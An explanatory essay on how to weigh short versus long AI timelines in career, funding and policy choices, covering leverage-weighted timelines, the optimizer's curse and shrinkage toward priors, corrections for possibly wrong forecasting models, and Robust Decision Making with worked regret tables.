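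If this person assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the median date, which Levin sets at the end of 2033, the job and the degree tie, because the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years that are each worth 1.4 times as much. When Levin replaces the median with a distribution of arrival dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Levin then stops treating the arrival of AI as a deadline, because important decisions about AI will be made both before and after it arrives. Some have probably been made already. Levin therefore considers how the importance of these decisions is spread over time. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Levin that roughly 15% of this importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

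The job scores the full weight of every period. The degree scores nothing before 2029, 1.4 times the weight of the next two periods, and the same as the job after 2036. The last period therefore cannot affect the choice. Without it, the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 and the job scores 15 + 45 = 60.

Levin then multiplies the importance of each period by the person's leverage in it, which is 3 before 2029, 1 in the two middle periods and 1/3 after 2036. The second row below shows the results, rescaled to add up to 100%. The third row reverses the multipliers, using 1/3 before 2029 and 3 after 2036.

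| Weights | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance alone | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | Degree, 63 to 60 |
| Multipliers 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | Job, 87 to 61 |
| Multipliers 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% | Degree, 37 to 29 |

With Levin's multipliers, the degree would have to double the value of each later year to match the job. If the multipliers are reversed, the degree is clearly better than the job, but 71% of the weight falls after 2036, when neither option has an advantage. Someone who believed the reversed multipliers should probably look for a third option whose benefits come later.

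The result therefore depends on the multipliers, for which Levin has little evidence. Levin based them on the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey within Coefficient Giving, and admits that this method is crude. Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, but considers the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones. The advice to take the job does not require a multiplier as high as 3, since the degree comes out ahead only if a year of work before 2029 is worth less than 1.2 times as much as a later one.

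### Reasons to act on short timelines

Levin's case for high leverage before 2029 comes mainly from Greenblatt. If AI develops slowly, governments and many new researchers will start working on the problem, and each person working on it today will matter less. If it develops quickly, the few people already working on it will contribute much of the total effort.

Short timelines are also more predictable. Planners can guess which companies and political leaders will be in charge in 2028, and roughly how the AI will work, so they can aim their efforts better. This advantage fades quickly. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's 2020 question, one contributor estimated that if transformative AI came within seven years, there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build it, a 20% chance that DeepMind would, and a 40% chance that someone else would. A plan built around those two companies would have missed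 Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and is now one of the leading developers.

Greenblatt adds, in a comment on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, that short timelines are riskier and that most efforts have more leverage in riskier worlds. By the p(1 − p) rule, the second claim depends on how large the risk is. For an optimist who puts the chance of avoiding disaster at 60% on short timelines and 80% on longer ones, the same shift in the odds achieves 1.5 times as much on short timelines. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 10% and 50%, it achieves only about a third as much, even though both agree that short timelines are riskier.

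Another argument, which Delaney calls option value, is that people can move from short-term work to long-term work more easily than the other way round. Suppose AI will arrive in either 5 or 15 years, and a research group spends the next five years preparing only for early arrival. If AI has not arrived by then, the group still has ten years to prepare for late arrival. But if AI does arrive in five years, a group that prepared only for late arrival will have no time left to prepare for early arrival. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives early.

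Some projects, however, have to start early, such as a movement that grows by recruitment or a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate. Delaney counts such projects as a reason to plan for longer timelines. Another of Delaney's reasons is that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later. People who expect the Trump administration to ignore calls for AI regulation also have a political reason to plan for longer timelines.

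Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date depends on the forecast. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. On that forecast, Delaney's target is around the start of 2029. Ord gives transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone, only a 20% chance within five years, which puts the target in the 2030s. Delaney also suggests that people specialize even when they agree on the forecast, with staff at AI companies focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

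### What success would be worth

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argue that the usual case for focusing on short timelines leaves out how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover.

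Let p be the chance of avoiding a takeover and v the value of the future if there is none, on a scale from 0, which is the value after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. An effort that moves these from p₀ and v₀ to p₁ and v₁ is worth:

p₁v₁ − p₀v₀ = (p₁ − p₀) × v₀ + p₁ × (v₁ − v₀)

MacAskill and Taylor call the first product takeover impact and the second trajectory impact. Research on keeping AI under control mainly has takeover impact, and it is most valuable in scenarios where the future would be good if AI did not take over. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power has trajectory impact and is most valuable where humanity is likely to avoid an AI takeover.

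To estimate v, they assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one and that reaching such a future requires clearing four hurdles. Each author then guesses the chance of clearing each hurdle, given success at the earlier ones. Multiplying the four chances gives v.

| Chance, if there is no AI takeover | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
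| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

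MacAskill and Taylor conclude that the future is worth 30–50% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 ones, and 55–90% more than on 2045 ones. The 90% figure is the result of an arithmetic error. They give the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 as 0.14, but it is 0.16, which lowers the figure to about 75%.

The future looks worse in 2045 largely because China is more likely to lead by then. Taylor puts the United States' chance of gaining a decisive lead at 85% on 2027 timelines and 35% on 2045 ones, and China's at 10% and 50%. Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China has such a lead. If the United States has it, the risk is 22% on 2027 timelines and 7% on 2045 ones. The total risk for 2027 is therefore 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, most of it from scenarios in which the United States leads. For 2045 the total is about 27%, almost all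 of it from scenarios in which China leads. This is slightly above the 25% in Taylor's row of the table.

They say short timelines have lower value mainly because the risk of extreme concentration of power is greater. The table does not clearly support this. Moving from 2027 to 2035 raises Taylor's product by 31%, but the row for concentration of power contributes only a 5% increase. The row for good values contributes 14% and the row for reflection and bargaining 10%. Taylor calls the numbers in these two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of those for reflection and bargaining. Their explanation may still be right, because power held by a hundred people would lower the chance of good values without counting as extreme.

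### Who should plan for which timelines

By MacAskill and Taylor's estimates, people should focus on 2027 timelines rather than 2035 timelines if they could reduce the risk of takeover more than about 1.5 times as much on the 2027 ones. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to do so. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on 2027 timelines and 80% on 2035 timelines, the p(1 − p) rule gives the shorter timelines a 1.5-fold advantage. That is enough to balance the higher value of a 2035 future, even before counting neglectedness.

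For donors, the forum essay *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* favours timelines closer to 2035. Nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety research in a year or two, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. On longer timelines, donors may also be able to pay for AI systems that do research, and the number of these can grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety funding comes, would also have more resources. The essay cites estimates that the number of people in the movement grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and its committed money by about 24%, excluding the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Growth of 10–25% a year from 2027 to 2035 would multiply resources by between two and six. Leverage would rise by less if governments and other donors also expanded their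 efforts.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively conclude that trajectory work has the most leverage on long timelines, because a takeover is less likely. Safety researchers would have had longer to work, and AI would probably improve more slowly once it had automated research. On the other hand, today's systems learn from human writing, so they may be unusually easy to train to respect human values. MacAskill and Taylor cannot tell whether trajectory work would achieve more or less on long timelines, since planners would know more by then but might have little influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

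Their estimates of v also affect which kind of work looks better. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% on 2035 timelines. With Taylor's v of 0.27, raising that chance by one point adds 0.0027 to expected value, while raising v by one point adds 0.008, about three times as much. With MacAskill's v of 0.068, raising v by one point adds almost 12 times as much as raising the chance by one point. Unless v is much harder to raise, trajectory work looks better, which supports focusing on long timelines. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against focusing on short timelines, but doubts both that so much of the work should go to improving the future and that such work has more leverage later.

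MacAskill and Taylor began the exercise expecting the future to be worth more on longer timelines. They now think the same estimates, made on a different day, could easily have ranked short timelines higher. They are more confident in the formula, in which the gain from preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

### Hedging and projects that pay off slowly

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for spreading effort across the dates when transformative AI might arrive. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, and even Kokotajlo's much earlier forecast puts the chance of arrival in any single American presidential term at no more than 35%. Ord recommends hedging, by which he means giving early AI somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge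 too little, while people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly and may even be betting on early arrival.

A commenter on the essay disagreed about the last group, arguing that many of them study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

Ord thinks people are too quick to give up on slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, from planning to a year or more after publication. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving sooner, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It should therefore go ahead if, without that risk, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as a project that takes effect at once. This calculation treats leverage as the same whenever AI arrives. If leverage is three times as high when AI arrives within five years, the early scenario has a weight of 0.2 × 3 =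 0.6, against 0.8 for the rest. The book then keeps 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, of its value and has to be at least 1.75 times as good as the quick project. Ord accepts that neglectedness can matter more than the chance of finishing too late, but notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that a best option taking 5 to 10 years to have an effect would remain the best about half the time.

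Nesov suggests in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that researchers could hand unfinished alignment research to capable AI systems to continue. Slow research would then have some value even if AI arrived early, provided that people still had time to use the results.

A community has a further reason to spread its efforts, because the most useful tasks in any scenario run out as more people take them on. If each doubling of effort in a scenario brings the same extra gain, effort is best divided in proportion to probability times leverage. Levin's weights would then put 44% of the effort into influencing decisions before 2029. An individual is too small to change the overall division and should work on whichever scenario is furthest below its best share. If 60% of the field already worked on the period before 2029, a newcomer who accepted Levin's weights should choose a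 later period.

### What would narrow the dispute

Neither Ord nor Levin claims to know with any confidence how the safety community now divides its effort among timelines. Delaney suggests measuring this. Grant records and a survey of staff time could give a rough answer. One of Delaney's readers proposed adding a table that rates the leverage of particular projects, such as international agreements or movement building, for each range of arrival dates.

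Coefficient Giving could also repeat its 2024 survey and ask how much a year of a given person's work would achieve in each period, which is what Levin needed to know. Rough answers would still be useful. For the master's degree, it would be enough to know whether the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above or below 1.2.

Forecasters could estimate the chance of avoiding a takeover separately for each arrival date, and say how much of their uncertainty is about whether the problem is easy or hard. Greenblatt's argument from risk would hold if most put that chance well above 50% for short timelines, but it would favour longer timelines if they put it near 10%.

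The value of slow projects is easier to study, since many have already ended. Ord's evidence consists largely of successes, including Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage donations to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined it. A fair test would also count the organisations that closed and the books that few people read, and record how many years each success took.

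## The case for correcting a model's answer before acting on it

A foundation that ranks ten projects by probability and leverage has to guess at both. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the top-ranked project is more likely than the rest to be overrated. People who want to correct a model's answer still aim for the highest expected value, but they don't accept the model's output as the expected value until they have allowed for its errors.

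### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, several options all have the same true value. An analyst estimates each one with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the analyst picks the highest, which usually overstates the option's value.

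| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If a foundation's estimates are typically off by $1 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will on average be worth about $1.5 million less than the foundation expects.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's average overestimate is never negative when the individual estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the truly best option's error, which averages zero.

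The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. When Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate fell from 0.85 to 0.54. They originally reported 0.22, but corrected a mistake in the simulation in 2007.

Shared errors weaken the curse too. If ten equally good options have errors with a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate falls from 1.54 to 0.77. If ten grant proposals all assume the same arrival date for advanced AI, an error in that date may distort all ten estimates, but it does less to push one proposal above the others.

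The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes people overvalue the option they chose, but that doesn't mean they chose badly. If similar options have equally reliable estimates, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The programmes' true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 well-studied programmes and 200 lives for 15 speculative ones. An evaluator who relied on the raw estimates picked a speculative programme 93% of the time, and most of those picks were wrong. On average, the speculative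 programme with the highest estimate was estimated to save 388 lives per million dollars but saved 78, while the well-studied programme with the highest estimate was estimated to save 194 and saved 155.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner would have believed about the option without the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is:

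corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how widely the planner expects the true values of such options to vary, and e is the standard deviation of the error. When e is small compared with s, w is close to 1 and the planner can use the estimate nearly unchanged. When e is large compared with s, the corrected estimate shrinks most of the way to the prior mean.

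Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a planner is comparing two projects:

| Project | Estimate | Error | Weight w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Well-studied | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The speculative project starts out looking two and a half times as good as the well-studied one and ends up looking less than a third as good.

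If the prior and the error sizes are right, a planner who picks the project with the highest corrected estimate should expect no disappointment on average. The corrected estimate is the average true value of all projects that would look like that one, so picking the highest adds no bias. In titotal's simulation, the correction multiplied well-studied estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. With the correction, the evaluator chose correctly between the two kinds of programme 75% of the time, compared with about 30% without it.

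### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made this case to donors in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was answering people who admit that an estimate is rough but use it anyway because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. Someone who reasons this way might let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that $1,000 given to medical research would save two lives.

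Someone who took average ratings at face value would choose a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky contrasts this with the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, which treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, three 5-star reviews give a rating of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

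Karnofsky's most extreme case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people if refused. If the threat has even a 0.01% chance of being real, a large enough number of victims seems to make paying the right choice. Karnofsky answers that the error in such a claim grows with the size of the claim. If the claimed value is X and the error is also about X, the corrected value is X / (X² + 1), using the same prior as before. The corrected value is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100, so a larger threat deserves less weight.

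Karnofsky objects to multiplying a doubtful estimate by 10% or 1% for safety, because a fixed discount ignores how unreliable the estimate is, and a big enough claim will overcome it. He doesn't think planners can usually calculate the proper correction with a formula either, because a sensible prior draws on too much of what they know. He would rather state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. He also gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support.

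Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for the essay ten years before Anthropic existed, and he mostly agreed with the essay in the discussion below it. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought writing out probabilities and payoffs often misleads people. He compared doing so to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is a poor comparison for the risk from AI, and likens warnings about AI to those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The probabilities of disaster that people cite for AI are far from tiny, which answers the mugging objection. A planner still has to correct the estimate of how much a given project would reduce the risk.

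### When the model itself may be wrong

The shrinkage formula assumes that the planner knows the typical size of the errors. A model that leaves out an important cause can be wrong by far more than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

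P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk would be 20%. The total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the model until it gave 0.5% would lower the total only to 2.45%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to 1.95%.

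The correction matters most for very small risks. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the disaster would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the total chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a serious flaw.

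They also give the real case of a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

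Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong usually lowers a very high probability. For example, a model might give a 99% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2035. If the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the milestone would have a 50% chance in that case, the corrected probability is 94.1%.

Ord and colleagues also apply the rule to their own paper. Even if their method had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million. Independent checks help more than refinements to a single argument, because a second argument can hold when the first fails.

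### How AI forecasters correct their models

AI forecasters mostly make these corrections by hand. For example, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, meaning AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. In December 2025, Eli Lifland adjusted that date to mid-2032.

Most of the shift was for undiscovered limitations and mistakes. The group's previous model had given a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had distrusted it enough to say 2030, and by late 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He wanted a smaller allowance for the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly. The rest was for training data, which the model assumes improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling it properly would lengthen timelines a bit. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident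 of arrival from 2062 to 2085.

Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, intuitively expected the Automated Coder sooner than the model suggested, within five years, but he mostly kept the model's answer. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Three months of new evidence had moved Lifland's date earlier by about as much as his correction had moved it later.

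Brendan Halstead made a similar correction in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's technical skill might improve faster than its judgement and alignment, which could hold back automation, and partly because unknowns are more likely to cause delay than to speed things up. Halstead also found the model's input data rough. Some considerations pointed towards earlier dates. For example, in early test results an AI system matched experts at choosing research directions, a skill the model does not use to predict when coding will be automated.

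The rule for a possibly wrong model can produce these figures from different sets of numbers. One set gives the model a 25% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, gives the Automated Coder a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. Another gives the model a 50% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2035. Someone who later found a serious flaw in the model would not know whether Halstead's forecast for 2030 should fall to 30% or only to 50%. Forecasters who correct by hand could avoid this by publishing both the chance that the model is wrong and the forecasts they would make if it were.

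Kokotajlo adopted the August model's forecast almost unchanged and with slightly more confidence. The group had estimated the arrival date from time horizons, from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar answers. This agreement is more reassuring if the methods make independent errors. Averaging three estimates cuts the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The three methods share the rest of the model, and the same people guessed their parameters. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing those parameters, but they acknowledge they may have favoured their existing views without realising it.

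By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. This milestone is more advanced than the Automated Coder, so they had abandoned the later dates their corrections had produced.

### Where the prior comes from

A planner who wants to correct an estimate must also estimate the prior. Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from.

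The prior's standard deviation can affect which option ranks higher. In the example of the two projects, suppose the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The speculative project's corrected value is then 5.0 and the well-studied one's is 3.9, so the speculative project is the better choice. The ranking changes when the standard deviation passes about 2.4.

How much to shrink an estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. In the discussion under Karnofsky's essay, Ord argued that a bell curve is the wrong shape for cases like Pascal's mugging. Suppose 99% of projects are worth nothing and 1% are worth 10. This prior has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of just under 1, almost the same as the prior in the example. But an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to 7.2 instead of 1.0, because an estimate that high probably comes from one of the rare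 good projects. Donors who think a few projects matter enormously and most achieve nothing should therefore discount a very high estimate much less than Karnofsky's formula implies.

A mistaken prior can make the correction worse than no correction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested cases where the analyst assumes that effects average zero but they are really larger. As the true effects grew, the shrunken estimates became less accurate and the raw ones more accurate. The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that estimating the chosen option's value accurately calls for a different correction than minimizing the loss from choosing the wrong option.

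Planners can also correct for the same doubt twice. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the optimiser's curse, partly because it is hard to do well. But GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. A further discount for the optimiser's curse would penalise that programme again for some of the same uncertainty. Forecasters make the same mistake if they widen the ranges of a model's parameters to allow for unknown problems and then move the final date for the same reason.

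Relying on gut feeling does not avoid the difficulty, as titotal points out, because gut feelings also contain errors, and one option may feel best only because its error is the most favorable. A planner often does not need an exact prior, though. To choose between the two projects, the planner only needs to know whether the true values of such projects typically vary by more or less than 2.4.

### Acting on a model that is probably wrong

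Some critics think a bad enough model should not guide decisions at all. After AI 2027 appeared, one of them objected to people making serious life choices based on a poorly supported timelines model. Defenders replied that people who ignore such a model still act on some view of the future, usually an unstated one in which the next decade looks much like the last. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar point about risk in general. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to work with whatever rough probabilities they can get.

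The rule of Ord and colleagues shows that a model can be a good reason to change a decision even if it is probably wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause mass unemployment within five years, and a model's estimate is 60%. Preparing costs 1 and saves 8 if the unemployment happens, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 12.5%. If the model has a 10% chance of being sound, and the official would otherwise still believe 10%, the combined estimate is 15% and the official should prepare. If the model has a 4% chance of being sound, the combined estimate is 12% and the official should not prepare. The official could ignore the model altogether only if they thought it had almost no chance of being sound.

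The official should also ask how this model came to their attention. If it was the most alarming of ten, its high figure may be largely due to an error that happened to push it upward, for the same reason that the project that looks best out of ten usually does worse than expected.

The critics have a stronger point about how people treat numbers. Amodei warned in 2011 that the language of expected value has a "dangerously seductive quality", because people who write numbers down are tempted to take them literally and forget the caveats. An official who reads a detailed forecast of 60% may settle on 50% instead of 15%, and would then pay up to 4 for preparations worth only 1.2. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this by saying that nobody should trust its model completely and by letting readers substitute their own guesses.

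GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to the idea that a planner can adjust a probability for uncertainty and then use it like any other. On this view, someone who reaches 15% through a chain of guesses should be more hesitant than someone who gets 15% from solid data. If both must act today and face the same payoffs, they should make the same choice under the expected value formula. If they can wait, the person who guessed has more to gain from further research, because it could easily move the estimate below 12.5% and save the cost of preparing.

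## The case for plans that hold up across many scenarios

A committee may be unable to agree on an expected value because its members disagree about the probabilities, which model to trust, or how to value the outcomes. Policy researchers call this deep uncertainty. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) quote a standard definition that covers people who know only that they do not know, as well as people who can list several plausible futures but cannot say which are more likely.

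Planners who face deep uncertainty often look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios. They accept a somewhat worse result in the scenario they expect to avoid a very bad result in another.

### How Robust Decision Making works

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, traces it to an argument there about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force sailed south. Sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to use the simulations to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight, and the sceptics wondered what use that insight was. Lempert thinks the sceptics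 should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring.

An expected value calculation uses probabilities from the start to rank actions. Robust Decision Making starts with a proposed plan, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and uses probabilities only at the end, if at all. An early climate policy study by David Robalino and Lempert shows these steps.

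They began by proposing four plans: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. They then built a model of how businesses choose between energy technologies, with 30 uncertain parameters, and ran each plan through 1,611 combinations of parameter values. A search algorithm picked these combinations to be as different from one another as possible, but each had to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000. Their projections of emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

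The tax alone and the combined plan consistently beat the other two, so Robalino and Lempert next looked for the conditions in which each of these did badly. Of the five parameters that mattered most, four described obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as how cautious buyers are and how quickly they learn from one another, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were small, and the combined plan did best otherwise.

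They calculated how much each plan lost in scenarios where the other was better. The loss was small when a plan included a subsidy that wasn't needed, but large when it left out one that was. They also mapped which plan was better for each combination of the probability of large obstacles and the probability of severe damage, so readers could see which plan was better given their own beliefs.

The last step is to revise the plan and test it again. Robalino and Lempert had concentrated on a few of the 30 parameters, so they also searched the rest for cases that would overturn their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. If it had found some, they would have changed the plan and repeated the process.

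Newer studies use algorithms to find a plan's weaknesses, a technique called scenario discovery. Suppose a government agency plans to spend four years training staff to test AI systems, and the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated cases. An algorithm might find 200 cases in which the time horizon doubles in under five months and the agency's budget arrives late, and that the plan fails in 160 of them. Those two conditions cover 80% of all the failures, and the plan fails in 80% of the cases that meet them. The agency can then look for a remedy, such as borrowing experts from universities, and run the cases again.

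### Choosing a plan by regret

Regret is how much worse an action does in a scenario than the best action for that scenario. Suppose the agency has three plans. Sprint puts the whole budget into measures that will be ready within two years. Build puts it into training and institutions that take a decade to mature, and Mixed does some of each. The table gives each plan's payoff on short, medium and long timelines, with its regret in brackets.

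| Plan | Short | Medium | Long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 (9) | 9 |
| Build | 1 (9) | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 9 |
| Mixed | 7 (3) | 5 (1) | 6 (4) | 4 |

The minimax-regret rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is Mixed. The payoffs already include leverage, because they measure what each plan would achieve in each scenario.

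Now suppose three officials want to maximize expected value but disagree about timelines:

| Chance of short, medium and long timelines | Sprint | Build | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 3.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Each official prefers a different plan. By their own estimates, the official who expects short timelines would lose 0.2 by settling for Mixed and 2.1 by settling for Build, while the one who expects long timelines would lose 1.1 with Mixed and 3.3 with Sprint. Mixed is therefore the easiest plan for all three to accept, even if they never agree on the probabilities.

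They can also work out how much agreement they need. If everyone puts medium timelines at 30%, Mixed has the highest expected value whenever the chance of short timelines is between 31% and 47.5%. Two officials who put that chance at 33% and 45% can agree on Mixed without settling their disagreement. This matters in politics, where opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without discussing the policy itself. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such conditions often undermines trust.

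More often, analysts who use Robust Decision Making count the scenarios in which a plan does well enough. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which voters can approve any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The result depends on what counts as "well enough". If a regret of up to 4 is acceptable, Mixed passes in all three scenarios and the other plans pass in two. If the limit is 2, Mixed passes only on medium timelines, while the others still pass in two scenarios.

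### How the list of scenarios can decide the answer

Suppose a committee member proposes a fourth scenario, in which AI stalls for decades and then returns in a new form that only a fully developed institution can handle. Build is worth 10 in this scenario, and Sprint and Mixed are worth 0. The largest regrets are now 10 for Sprint, 9 for Build and 10 for Mixed, so the minimax-regret rule favours Build.

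The choice has changed because the list of scenarios is longer, even though the committee has learned nothing new about AI. An expected value planner who began with the 40%, 30% and 30% weights would switch to Build only if they gave the fourth scenario more than about an 8% chance. The minimax-regret rule requires the switch even if the chance is one in a million, so whoever draws up the list can decide the outcome without stating a probability.

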